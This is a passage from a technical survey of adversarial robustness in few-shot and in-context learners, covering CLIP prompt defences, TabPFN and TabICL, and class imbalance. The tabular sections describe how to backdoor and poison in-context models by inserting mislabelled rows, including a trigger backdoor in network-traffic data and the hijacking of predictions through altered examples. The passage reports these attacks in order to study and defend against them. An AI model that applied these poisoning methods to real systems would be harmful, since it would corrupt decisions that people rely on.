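| Method | Clean, training classes | Robust, training classes | Clean, new classes | Robust, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 44.51% | 14.62% | 42.16% | 16.14% |
| Ordinary adversarial prompt tuning | 58.62% | 27.40% | 30.13% | 10.96% |
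| ADAPT (text) | 60.04% | 27.48% | 38.98% | 15.65% |
| FAP | 58.00% | 27.96% | 39.77% | 16.17% |
| ADAPT (text and image) | 56.82% | 28.52% | 41.39% | 17.76% |

Ordinary tuning nearly doubles robust accuracy on the training classes but lowers it by 5 points on new ones. The text version of ADAPT prevents most of this drop, though it still does slightly worse on new classes than an untuned prompt. Removing either of the two extra terms in its loss reduces robust accuracy on new classes, to 13.16% without the λ term and 12.54% without the β term.

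These scores have passed a reasonable set of tests. ADAPT uses no randomness at test time, and Chen and colleagues ran all four AutoAttack attacks on the new classes of ten datasets. The text-and-image version's robust accuracy fell from 16.45% under PGD to 13.79% under AutoAttack, compared with 13.18% for the hand-written prompt under AutoAttack. They also designed an attack that uses the decoys to choose the most confusable wrong classes, which lowered the text version's robust accuracy on new classes from 15.65% to 13.66%.

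A larger encoder improves robust accuracy far more than a better prompt does. With a large TeCoA encoder, robust accuracy on new classes at the same budget was 40.04% with the hand-written prompt alone and 40.83% with the text-and-image version of ADAPT.

### Defences at test time

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, introduced the first defence for CLIP that needs no training. They noticed that a little random noise moves the features of an attacked image less than those of a clean one. Their method, TTC, adds noise n to each incoming image and measures the relative shift in its features f:

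‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

If the shift is below 0.2, TTC treats the image as attacked. It then takes two PGD steps that move the features as far as possible from their current position, within a budget of 4/255. The attack on a public backbone in the previous section uses the same calculation, but here the user runs it to undo an attacker's change.

Other defences use random views, which are altered copies of the image such as crops and flips. R-TPT adjusts the text prompt for each image until the views give confident predictions, and relies most on views that agree. ATAC compares the features of several views to estimate which way the attack moved the image's features, then moves them back.

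*Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes the usual test of such defences, in which PGD generates an adversarial image against plain CLIP and the defence then processes that image. This represents an attacker who has downloaded CLIP but does not know about the defence.

Accuracy falls sharply when the attacker knows the defence. *ATAC* (2025) reports results for adaptive attacks on six datasets with a perturbation budget of 4/255. TTC's average accuracy fell from 16.46% to 1.28% under an attack that Xing and colleagues had themselves proposed and an outside group ran. ATAC's own accuracy fell from 76.67% to 7.21%.

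A second problem with the higher scores is that ordinary PGD leaks information about the correct answer. It uses the true label to push the features away from the right class, so a defence that reverses the push benefits from that information. On photographs of aircraft, ATAC had about 50% accuracy under this attack, although undefended CLIP classifies only about 20% of clean aircraft photographs correctly. When PGD aimed at a chosen wrong class instead, ATAC's average accuracy on another set of six datasets fell from 81.36% to 35.44%.

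In *ReACT-CLIP*, strong corrections of this kind gave up to 85.3% accuracy on attacked images, although the model classifies only 66.5% of clean images correctly. The remedy is to count an attacked image as correct only if CLIP also classified it correctly before the attack. Even with this rule, the accuracy of the paper's new defence rose from 58.47% at 1/255 to 59.83% at 16/255, which suggests that the attack was not adapted to the defence.

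### Closed-loop bidirectional prompting

Liu and colleagues combine prompt tuning with random views at test time. Two small trained networks connect CLIP's encoders, which stay fixed. The method classifies an image in five steps:

1. The text encoder computes class vectors from hand-written descriptions, which serve as an anchor.
2. The first network turns the class vectors into image prompts, and the image encoder processes the image together with them.
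3. The second network uses the image's features to adjust the text prompt for this image, and the text encoder computes new class vectors.
4. The first network computes new image prompts from those vectors, and the image encoder processes the image again.
5. The method does this for 32 random views and averages their class scores, giving more weight to views whose features resemble those of other views.

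With 16 examples per class, it averaged 72.67% clean accuracy and 65.08% robust accuracy at 1/255 across the 11 datasets on which FAP had 34.61% robust accuracy. With one example per class, it had 41.13% robust accuracy, while the earlier methods averaged about 2.43%.

Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a perturbation δ can move the final image features:

shift ≤ Lₓ ‖δ‖ / (1 − q)

They measured q at about 0.0001, so repeating the loop hardly magnifies a disturbance. But Lₓ is the sensitivity of the image encoder, where CLIP is weak, and the bound does not reduce it.

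Most of the robustness seems to come from the random views. When Liu and colleagues removed the anchor and both networks, the model still had 84.46% robust accuracy on Caltech101 and 35.58% on DTD, a dataset of textures, compared with 67.33% and 31.33% for FAP. The full method reached 92.01% and 57.57%, and the closed loop contributed less than a point of that on each dataset. On DTD at 4/255, the full method had 10.26% robust accuracy with one view and 47.21% with four.

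The comparison with FAP is uneven because FAP classifies a single image without averaging. Liu and colleagues credit the anchor for the 1-shot result, but the views could also explain much of it.

### Does the 65.08% hold up?

Because the views are random, a proper attack has to average the gradient over several draws. Liu and colleagues state that gradients pass through every component, with the choice of similar views held fixed. They also ran an averaged-gradient attack, but only on two datasets. These are the results for 16-shot models at 1/255, all under 100-step PGD:

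| Method and attack | DTD | Caltech101 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop prompting, main comparison | 57.57% | 92.01% |
| Closed-loop prompting, gradient from one draw | 22.93% | 68.64% |
| Closed-loop prompting, gradient averaged over four draws | 19.28% | 60.37% |
| FAP, main comparison | 31.33% | 67.33% |

Under the averaged attack, the new method scores below FAP on both datasets. FAP has no random views to average over, though a stronger attack might lower its scores too. Liu and colleagues conclude that their gains do not come from masked gradients, but in this test they compare the method only with R-TPT, which scored 17.31% and 57.44%.

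The one-draw attack already lowers accuracy on DTD by 35 points, although it is nominally the same attack as in the main comparison. Liu and colleagues do not explain why the results differ. The main attack may have reused a fixed set of views, whereas the adaptive test drew fresh ones while computing gradients.

Their other results also support this. With 32 views, the 16-shot DTD model had 47.34% accuracy under ordinary PGD at 4/255, but only about 19% under the averaged attack at 1/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the attack budget, so at 4/255 it can be no higher than about 19%.

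Repeating the attack eight times from different starting points cut accuracy at 1/255 from 57.6% to 37.8% on DTD and from 85.2% to 54.9% on pets. By comparison, 20 restarts lowered the accuracy of an adversarially meta-trained R2-D2 by only about one percentage point. Part of the larger drop may be due to chance, because an image with a 90% probability of staying correctly classified in each independent attempt has only a 43% probability of doing so in all eight.

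The partial AutoAttack test used two versions of Auto-PGD but not the gradient-free Square Attack, and covered only pets and DTD. Liu and colleagues label the tested models as 16-shot, but the clean accuracies of 85.04% and 44.86% match those of the models trained on ImageNet alone. The 16-shot models had clean accuracies of 90.84% and 62.88%. The headline result therefore seems not to have been tested with AutoAttack.

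No outside group appears to have published an attack on closed-loop prompting. These problems don't affect its 7-point gain in clean accuracy over FAP, but its robust accuracy is at most 65.08%, and probably well below that.

### Why scores at 1/255 and 8/255 are not comparable

At 8/255, an attacker can move a linear score eight times as far as at 1/255. *ReACT-CLIP* shows the effect on the same encoders, averaged over 12 datasets:

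| Encoder | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 26.40% | 4.73% | 0.40% |
| FARE | 22.83% | 0.87% | 0.13% |

Accuracy at one attack budget can't be converted to accuracy at another by a fixed factor, because the drop depends on how many images are misclassified only under the larger budget. TeCoA and FARE are less than 4 points apart at 1/255, but at 4/255 TeCoA's accuracy is more than five times FARE's.

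The 65.08% at 1/255 therefore does not beat the 50.52% that Dong and colleagues' co-distillation method kept on 5-shot miniImageNet under AutoAttack at 8/255. The tasks also differ, since the miniImageNet tasks have five classes, while the CLIP tests use all of each dataset's classes, up to 1,000 for ImageNet.

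## Models that learn from examples in their input

A model that learns from examples in its input can resist perturbed queries on tasks it has never seen, even when the examples are clean. The only proof of this so far is for a simplified transformer trained on perturbed queries. The models people use on real tables were trained in the ordinary way, and small changes to a query mislead them about as easily as they mislead older methods. A single false row among hundreds or thousands is often enough to change a prediction that an attacker targets.

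### TabPFN as a meta-learner

TabPFN is a transformer that makes predictions about the rows of a table. The user supplies a support set of labelled rows, such as past loans marked as repaid or not, and a query, which is a new row without a label. The model returns class probabilities for the query in one pass.

Pre-training is the outer loop of meta-learning. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (Hu and Ghelichi, 2026) describes how TabPFN trains on millions of synthetic tables, each a small learning task. The columns mean something different in every table, so the weights have to encode a procedure for getting answers from labelled rows, rather than the answers themselves.

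Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, found that late in the network, the second version of TabPFN spreads its attention over the labelled rows and takes something close to a weighted vote of their labels. A plain vote with the same weights was 80.4% accurate on 49 datasets, compared with 85.4% for the full model. Making all the weights equal reduced accuracy to 49%, about the same as always choosing the largest class.

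TabICL, a similar model with slightly higher accuracy, behaves more like ProtoNet. Assigning each query to the class with the nearest average representation gave 85.4% accuracy, one percentage point below the full model.

An attacker can therefore change the query, which alters how it compares with the labelled rows, or change the labelled rows, which alters the vote itself. Tampering with the rows is the counterpart of support poisoning in image learners. (A surplus of rows with one label can also bias the answer without any attacker.)

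### Robust pre-training that carries over to new tasks

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proved when robustness to perturbed queries carries over to unseen tasks. Each task has two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and generates its inputs by

x = y U a, with a drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ

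Each task has its own random matrix U, which rotates (or reflects) the d-dimensional input space. The two classes form clouds of points centred on Uμ and −Uμ. All tasks share μ and Σ, so a new task has the same pair of clouds in a new orientation, which the model has to infer from the examples.

The attacker may move the query by a Euclidean distance of at most B, which Kumano writes as ε√d. The examples stay clean. The model is a linear transformer, which leaves out the softmax step that normally turns attention scores into weights adding up to one. The theorem needs four assumptions:

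- The mean μ is not zero, and the data vary in every direction.
- The budget B is smaller than the length of μ. With a larger budget, the attacker could cancel the difference between the classes.
- The transformer has at least r layers, where r is the number of distinct variances (eigenvalues of Σ) among the directions in which the class means differ.
- The loss is smooth and strictly convex, always falls as the score for the right class rises, and has bounded first and second derivatives. The usual logistic loss qualifies.

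The benchmark is the robust Bayes error, the lowest error under attack that any classifier could reach, even one that knew the task exactly. In unrotated coordinates, the classifier that reaches it has the weights

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹ μ, where τ solves τ ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹ μ‖₂ = B

Without an attack, τ is zero and each direction's weight is proportional to its mean divided by its variance. As the attack budget grows, τ increases and directions with low variance get less extra weight.

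Suppose that pre-training uses T tasks with N clean examples each, perturbs the queries, and finds the weights with the lowest loss within a sufficiently large limit on their size. Kumano proved that, with high probability, the error under attack on any task in the family then satisfies

error − robust Bayes error ≤ C (1/√T + 1/N)

The constant C depends on the data, the network, the loss and the budget. With enough pre-training tasks and examples, the model comes arbitrarily close to the best possible classifier for a new task. It needs no perturbed examples and no further training.

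With ordinary pre-training, error under attack stays a fixed amount above the optimum whenever B is above zero and r is at least 2, even with unlimited tasks and examples. The network can represent the robust weights, but training on the clean loss leads it to the weights with τ = 0. If r is 1, the two sets of weights point in the same direction, so ordinary pre-training is enough.

### A case with two features

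With μ = (3, 1), variances of 1 and 0.1, and a budget of about 1.68, the best weights without an attack are (3/1, 1/0.1) = (3, 10). The second feature gets the larger weight because it hardly varies, even though its mean is small. Under attack, τ = 0.9 solves the equation for the budget, and the best weights become (3/1.9, 1/1.0), or about (1.58, 1).

The change makes sense because an attacker with a budget of 1.68 can push the second feature from its mean of 1 to −0.68, which reverses its sign. The same push leaves the first feature at 1.32. Kumano's formula for the error of a linear classifier under attack is

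error = Φ( −(μ·w − B‖w‖₂) / √(wᵀΣw) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The formula gives these results:

| Weights | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 10), best without an attack | 0.0007% | 37.1% |
| (1.58, 1), best under attack | 0.018% | 5.4% |
| (3, 1), the mean itself | 0.046% | 6.0% |

The last row helps explain the condition on depth. A single layer that treats every rotation alike can use only the mean μ of the examples after each is multiplied by its label. Each further layer can bring in another power of the covariance Σ, so two layers can combine μ with Σμ. Two layers are enough here because (1.58, 1) is about 1.05μ − 0.53Σμ.

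But the mean alone comes within a point of the optimum, so depth may matter less in practice than the theorem suggests. In Kumano's simulations, where r was 10, a two-layer model was close to optimal.

### The costs, and the distance to deployed models

Robust pre-training lowers clean accuracy, even with unlimited data. In the two-feature case, errors without an attack become almost 30 times as frequent, though they remain rare. Robust prediction also needs more examples. In a setting that Kumano analysed separately, one example was enough to come within a fixed distance of the best clean error, but coming within the same distance of the best robust error required a number of examples that grows with √d.

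Both costs appeared in simulations with 100 dimensions, ten layers and 1,000 pre-training tasks:

| Examples per task | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, robust | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6% | 63.5% | 84.8% | 67.8% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 45.1% | 93.6% | 76.6% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 45.1% | 94.0% | 77.6% |

More examples made the ordinary model more accurate on clean queries but less robust, probably because it could better identify the low-variance features that an attacker can reverse. (Its robust accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 13 points at 1,000 examples.)

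The theorem is still far from a guarantee for TabPFN or a language model. Deployed transformers use softmax attention and other nonlinear layers, and real tasks differ by more than a rotation. The main result also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss. Kumano proved that gradient descent with infinitely small steps reaches that loss, but only for two layers and r of at most 2, with just the last layer's attention matrix trained. The impossibility result compares only adversarial training and ordinary training, so it does not rule out other defences.

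Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with softmax attention. The models had to distinguish two unseen classes of photographs from 50 examples of each, using compressed images. On Caltech256, a set of object photographs, adversarial pre-training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On TinyImageNet, it raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. Always giving the same answer would score 50%, so the model gained hardly any useful robustness on TinyImageNet.

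### Perturbed queries in real tables

Changes to a table have to be plausible as well as small. For example, a salary cannot be negative, and a total has to match its parts. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) used an attack that respects such rules. The attack first follows the gradient, as PGD does, and then runs an evolutionary search on the rows where that failed.

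They tested it on credit applications, web addresses (to detect phishing) and records of intensive-care patients. The scores measure how many positive-class rows the model classified correctly before and after the attack. STG is a neural network trained separately for each dataset, and XGBoost is a widely used method that combines many decision trees.

| Model | Credit, clean | Credit, attacked | Web, clean | Web, attacked | Patients, clean | Patients, attacked |
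|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 59.7% | 9.0% | 97.1% | 25.2% | 70.7% | 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% | 10.2% | 96.7% | 20.2% | 75.5% | 30.5% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% | 10.3% | 97.4% | 16.3% | 80.4% | 35.7% |
| STG | 66.0% | 52.6% | 93.3% | 56.9% | 77.6% | 63.6% |

The in-context models were about as fragile as XGBoost and much more fragile than STG, so in-context learning by itself seems neither to cause the fragility nor to fix it.

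The search stage makes the attack much stronger. On web addresses, the gradient stage alone left TabICL's score at 82.9%, and adding the search lowered it to 20.2%. The table uses 100 search rounds, and even 20.2% may be too high, because both in-context models' scores on this dataset more than halved when the researchers raised the number of rounds from 50 to 200.

An attacker does not need access to the model. On credit applications, rows perturbed to fool an unrelated neural network cut TabPFN's score to 9.9%, almost as low as a direct attack did.

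### Defending a model through its examples

Djilani and colleagues' defence leaves the weights alone and changes the labelled rows. Adversarial in-context learning, as they call it, works as follows:

1. Split the labelled rows into five parts.
2. Attack the rows of one part, with the other four parts serving as the model's examples.
3. Put the perturbed rows back among the examples with their correct labels.
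4. Repeat for the other parts, then reshuffle and start again, for up to 20 rounds.

Each attack starts from the original clean rows, so the perturbations do not build up beyond the budget. The defence used a budget of 0.3 and the test attack a budget of 0.5. These are the scores under the full attack, compared with ordinary adversarial fine-tuning of the weights:

| Model and dataset | No defence | Perturbed examples | Fine-tuned weights |
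|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, credit | 9.0% | 41.2% | 12.0% |
| TabPFN, web | 25.2% | 69.4% | 31.2% |
| TabPFN, patients | 30.8% | 51.5% | 31.1% |
| TabICL, credit | 10.2% | 39.6% | 20.4% |
| TabICL, web | 20.2% | 75.6% | 22.6% |
| TabICL, patients | 30.5% | 54.7% | 32.2% |

Changing the examples worked far better than changing the weights. With MAML, by contrast, perturbing 25 support images during adaptation gave almost no robustness. An in-context model may have up to 10,000 labelled rows here, and it relies on them for everything specific to the task. However, the fine-tuning used a very small learning rate, so a better-tuned version might narrow the gap. The fine-tuning also started from ordinary pre-training and ran for at most 20 epochs, so it is a poor test of adversarial pre-training.

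Nor does the defence contradict Kumano's impossibility result, which applies to clean examples.

Clean performance changed little. TabPFN's overall accuracy fell from 96.4% to 95.3% on web addresses and from 85.8% to 85.4% on patients. The defence needs a strong attack to train on. With the gradient stage alone, TabPFN reached only 14.7% on credit and 25.9% on web addresses.

Specialised networks with adversarial training can still do better. Their best scores were 69.9% on credit, 91.8% on web addresses and 66.6% on patients, though each came from a different network. The network with the best score on web addresses got 0% on credit, even without an attack. Scores for the positive class alone can also be misleading, because a model that put every row in that class would get 100%.

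### Context hijacking

If the attacker can change the examples, a simple in-context learner has no protection at all. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, studied attacks that force a chosen answer, known as context hijacking. Their theorem covers a one-layer linear transformer that predicts a number from M examples by

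ŷ = (1/M) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢᵀ W x

An attacker can make this prediction take any value by replacing any one example. Suppose there are 40 examples and each contributes 2 to the sum being averaged, so the prediction is 2. To change the prediction to −3, the attacker needs a sum of −120. The other 39 examples contribute 78, so the replacement must contribute −198.

The attacker can make either the false example's label or its inputs extreme and keep the other ordinary, but the theorem does not establish that both can look ordinary. Capping the size of each example's contribution would limit the damage, much as trimming extreme distances protects a few-shot image classifier.

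Transformers with the same design as the language model GPT-2 were also vulnerable. Anwar and colleagues trained them on linear regression with 20 input features and 40 examples. An attacker could bring an eight-layer model's output close to a chosen target by changing the inputs of one example, but generally had to alter several labels if only labels could be changed.

Adversarial training helped, and some of the protection extended to larger attacks. Models trained against three altered examples became much more robust to seven. Training with altered examples from the start worked about as well as adding them only in a shorter final phase. Accuracy on unaltered data fell slightly after training against altered inputs and moderately after training against altered labels.

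Longer contexts helped only if the number of altered examples stayed the same. When the attacker could alter a fixed share of the examples, context length made almost no difference.

Evidence is mixed on whether deeper transformers are more robust. Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from more layers, whereas *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) found that deeper transformers were more robust, according to Kumano's review. The first study examined regression and the second classification.

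Attacks transferred well between small transformers but poorly between large ones, even when the large ones differed only in their random starting weights. Poisoned support images also transferred poorly.

### Corrupted tables and average accuracy

Biloš and colleagues compared TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 datasets under eight kinds of corruption. They retrained XGBoost on the corrupted rows, so both methods learned from the same bad data. They applied each corruption by a fixed rule and did not search for the most damaging change to each table. Hub poisoning, for example, flips the labels of the rows with the smallest average distance to all the others, which should influence TabPFN's predictions most.

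| Corruption | TabPFN | XGBoost | TabPFN's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 82.8% | 2.6 |
| Extra rows of noise | 84.5% | 82.1% | 2.4 |
| Hub poisoning | 82.8% | 78.2% | 4.6 |
| Wrongly labelled row at a class centre | 85.5% | 82.7% | 2.9 |
| Flipped labels near the class boundary | 84.3% | 81.9% | 2.4 |
| Cube-type distortion of values | 84.8% | 82.8% | 2.0 |
| Exponential-type distortion of values | 81.0% | 79.6% | 1.4 |
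| Values replaced by their ranks | 75.6% | 73.7% | 2.0 |
| Main directions of variation shrunk, others enlarged | 79.6% | 75.8% | 3.9 |

TabPFN was more accurate on average under every corruption, although its lead under rank replacement could be due to chance. It started 2.6 points ahead, and that lead narrowed in five of the eight cases, so it was not consistently more robust.

Hub poisoning and rank replacement hurt TabPFN and TabICL more than they hurt a small neural network trained on the same data. Biloš and colleagues argue from this that the attacks exploit the way TabPFN and TabICL compare rows. But XGBoost does not compare rows this way, and on the 24 datasets used for that comparison, hub poisoning lowered its score by 4.8 points, compared with 3.9 for TabPFN and 3.3 for TabICL. So other flexible methods share at least part of the weakness.

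Random errors do much less harm than deliberately chosen ones. Hu and Ghelichi gave TabPFN synthetic tables with 6,000 rows and mislabelled up to 35% of the rows at random, and its ability to rank the two classes did not decline. The tables had only two informative columns, and random mistakes largely cancel out across that many rows.

### Attacks on a chosen prediction

An attacker usually cares about particular rows, and average accuracy can hide the damage to them. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a table of network traffic. They altered 10 of 2,000 labelled rows by setting certain columns to an extreme value and marking the rows as harmless. When malicious traffic had the same value in those columns, TabPFN-2.5 classified it as harmless 95.9% of the time and TabICL 99.7%. Accuracy on other traffic hardly changed.

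By comparison, corrupting 20% of the labels without adding a trigger left TabPFN-2.5 with 98.9% accuracy and TabICL with 88.2%. Filling up to 20% of the table with genuine, correctly labelled rows from near the class boundary did not systematically reduce either model's accuracy. The attacker's freedom to invent rows thus mattered more than the number of rows. The trigger was easy to spot, though, because it set the chosen columns ten standard deviations above their average.

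An even simpler attack is to copy the row whose prediction the attacker wants to change and give the copy the wrong label. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) tested this on 30 datasets, each with 432 to 2,400 labelled rows. One mislabelled copy reversed 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's, and three copies reversed almost all of them. Copies with the right label reversed almost none, which shows that the false label caused the reversals. Predictions for other rows hardly changed.

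Some conventional models have the same weakness. When Alparslan trained a random forest on the poisoned tables, it changed its answer almost every time, and CatBoost, another tree-based method, did so about as often as the in-context models. Logistic regression hardly ever did. With in-context learning, however, a false row takes effect as soon as the model reads the table, without retraining, and the attacker can delete it afterwards.

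The attacker must know the target row in advance and be able to write to the table, but needs no access to the model. Checking for labelled rows that duplicate the query would catch this version of the attack. Alparslan did not test whether slightly altered copies would get past such a check. Most of the rows that withstood five false copies already had correctly labelled duplicates in the table.

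## Uneven class sizes within a few-shot task

When the classes in a support set differ in size, few-shot learners lose accuracy mainly because they miss examples of the smallest classes. A learner given one image of a finch and nine of catamarans may almost never predict "finch". Adding altered copies of the scarce images recovers much of the lost accuracy, but meta-training on uneven tasks often does not help. Models that match images to text have the same weakness, though a written description of a class can partly make up for missing photographs. Language models also tend to favour the most common label in the prompt.

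### Linear, step and random imbalance

Ochal and colleagues distinguish three patterns of imbalance within a task:

- **Linear:** class sizes rise in equal steps, as with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 examples. A milder version has 4, 4, 5, 6 and 6.
- **Step:** every class is either small or large, as with 1, 9, 9, 9 and 9.
- **Random:** each class size is an independent draw, with every number from 1 to 9 equally likely. One draw might give 2, 9, 4, 1 and 7.

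The imbalance ratio ρ is 1.5 for the milder linear set and 9 for the other examples. Normalised entropy describes the whole distribution better, and *Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses it for medical datasets:

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ / ln N

Here pₖ is the share of examples in class k and N is the number of classes. A balanced set scores 1. With ρ = 9, the linear set scores 0.89 and the step set 0.92, but a set with nine catamarans and one example of each other class scores only 0.65.

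### Why ProtoNet disfavours small classes

ProtoNet assigns a query to the class with the nearest average, and class size affects how near that average is. An average of few examples is a noisy estimate of the class's true mean, and the noise moves it further from nearly every query.

Suppose features vary independently around their class mean, with variance σ² in each of d dimensions. Class a has Kₐ support examples and class b has K_b, and D is the distance between the two true means. For a query x from class a, the expected squared distances to the two prototypes are

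E‖x − cₐ‖² = dσ² + dσ²/Kₐ

E‖x − c_b‖² = D² + dσ² + dσ²/K_b

The query therefore lies nearer to the wrong prototype, on average, when

D² < dσ² (1/Kₐ − 1/K_b)

For a finch class with one example and a catamaran class with nine, the limit is about 0.89dσ². It falls to 0.08dσ² with four and six examples, and to zero with equal sizes. Most errors are finch queries classified as catamarans, because the noise that makes finch queries harder to classify correctly makes catamaran queries easier.

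Subtracting an estimate of dσ²/K from each squared distance would remove the bias in this simple model, but the finch prototype would still be noisy.

### How much accuracy the learners lost

In 2021, Ochal and colleagues tested ten methods on miniImageNet with a four-layer backbone. The meta-learners had trained on balanced 5-way 5-shot tasks. Each result covers three training runs, with 600 test tasks per run. The support set had 25 images in most settings (an average of 25 for random imbalance) and 37 in the step setting. Every class had 15 queries, so a learner could not gain by favouring the large classes.

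With 1 to 9 random examples per class, metric-based methods, which compare features as ProtoNet does, lost 8.4 points of accuracy on average. The paper reports an average loss of 17.1 points for optimization-based methods, which take gradient steps on the support set, but this disagrees with its table of accuracies. In the table, MAML and two of its relatives lost 10 to 12 points, and including the two fine-tuned baselines raises the average only to 12.6. The 17.1-point figure matches the loss of one of those baselines, Baseline++, which fits a head based on the angle between feature vectors.

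On the step task, the methods lost about 5 points despite having 12 extra images.

The losses are very uneven across classes. The table gives the recall for each class in the linear 1-to-9 task, meaning the share of its queries that the learner classified correctly:

| Learner | 1 example | 3 examples | 5 examples | 7 examples | 9 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned head | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
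| MAML | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| ProtoNet | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Relation Net | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Matching Net | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| DKT | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

Guessing would give a recall of 0.20, so most learners did far worse than chance on the smallest class. The large classes suffered from low precision. Only about half of the queries ProtoNet assigned to the nine-example class belonged there.

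### Why some learners held up better

Relation Net, Matching Net and DKT lost only about 5 points of accuracy on tasks with random class sizes from 1 to 9. All three overtook Baseline++ on these tasks, though it had been the most accurate method on balanced tasks, with 66.43%.

DKT fits a separate Gaussian process for each class. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that becomes less certain when it has fewer examples, and Ochal and colleagues think this lets DKT adjust its predictions to the number of examples. Relation Net replaces ProtoNet's distance with a small network that learns to compare a query with a class average. This network can give some features more weight and draw curved boundaries, so it may depend less on an accurate average.

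They point out that Matching Net compares the query with each support example separately. This can't entirely remove the effect of class size, because the model adds up the comparisons for each class, so nine catamaran examples contribute nine terms. Its recall of 0.15 on the smallest class also shows a remaining bias. None of these explanations comes from an experiment that changed only the proposed mechanism.

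### Oversampling and weighted losses

Random oversampling repeats images from the smaller classes until every class is as large as the largest. The augmented version also crops, flips and recolours the repeated images. Ochal and colleagues applied both to learners that had trained on balanced tasks, changing only the support set at meta-testing. These are the accuracies with 1 to 9 random examples per class:

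| Learner | Balanced task | Uneven, no remedy | Plain oversampling | Augmented oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline++ | 66.43% | 49.28% | 58.76% | 62.87% |
| Fine-tuned head | 62.67% | 49.72% | 51.11% | 57.99% |
| MAML | 61.83% | 50.83% | 54.96% | 58.15% |
| ProtoNet | 64.37% | 55.54% | 52.37% | 59.08% |
| Relation Net | 64.76% | 58.86% | 56.08% | 60.50% |
| DKT | 62.92% | 58.66% | 58.47% | 59.43% |

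Augmented oversampling helped every learner here. In the linear 1-to-9 task, it raised recall on the one-example class from 0.03 to 0.23 for ProtoNet and from 0.00 to 0.34 for MAML. It also lowered recall on the largest class, from 0.84 to 0.75 for ProtoNet and from 0.85 to 0.67 for MAML.

Plain oversampling made ProtoNet worse. Nine copies of one finch photograph have the same average as the original, so they cannot help. With three robin photographs, six random repeats usually give some photographs more weight than others, which makes the average noisier. This explains why ProtoNet got worse but perhaps not by how much, because it also lost 3 points on the mild 4-to-6 task, where repeating two of four photographs hardly affects the noise.

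Cropping and recolouring probably help because they average out some details of framing and colour, though they add no information about what other finches look like. When the imbalance was mild, the altered images lowered accuracy by about a point for ProtoNet, Relation Net and Matching Net, so this approach is most useful when the imbalance is large.

Learners with an inner loop can instead weight the loss, so that the larger classes no longer dominate it. The simplest version divides each example's loss by the size of its class, which gives the finch nine times the weight of each catamaran. A gentler version replaces the class size n with an "effective number" of examples:

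(1 − βⁿ) / (1 − β)

With β = 0.8, nine catamaran photographs count as 4.3, so the single finch photograph gets 4.3 times the weight of each catamaran photograph. Focal loss ignores class sizes and gives more weight to examples the model classifies poorly. Once the model has fitted its only finch photograph, however, focal loss gives that photograph little weight, even if the model would misclassify every other finch.

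The evidence on these losses is inconsistent. The main text of the 2021 study reports that the weighted loss lowered accuracy by 3 points compared with no remedy, while the appendix reports that this loss performed much like augmented oversampling. The gentler version was no better than simple weighting, and focal loss gave no significant advantage. The study supports oversampling more strongly, and oversampling also works for learners without an inner loop.

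### Bayesian TAML: learning how much each class should count

A fixed weighting rule may overcorrect. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Balance*, let meta-training choose the weights instead. Their method, Bayesian TAML, changes MAML's inner loop to

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − γ α Σ_c ω_c ∇L(θₖ; S_c)

S_c contains the support examples of class c, and ω_c determines how strongly they affect the update. The α values are learned step sizes, and γ lengthens or shortens the steps for the whole task. Another variable, z, adjusts the starting weights when a task is unlike those in meta-training.

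A small network calculates the balancing values from the support set. For each class, it receives the average, the variance and the number of examples. It needs the number because the average doesn't depend on class size alone and can't be used to recover it. The variance helps the network avoid overrating a class of near-copies of one image. The method is Bayesian in that it draws the balancing values from learned distributions and averages the predictions over several draws.

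In tests where class sizes ranged from 1 to 50, Bayesian TAML reached 71.46% on miniImageNet, compared with 69.11% for ProtoNet and 66.64% for MAML. Half of these tasks had equal class sizes, though, so the scores do not measure robustness to imbalance alone. A separate test on CIFAR-FS isolated the class weights:

| Method | 10 per class | 5 to 25 | 1 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 73.60% | 71.15% | 67.43% |
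| Learned step sizes (Meta-SGD) | 73.25% | 72.68% | 71.61% |
| Learned step sizes, divided by class size | 71.33% | 72.43% | 72.23% |
| Learned step sizes and class weights | 73.44% | 73.20% | 72.86% |

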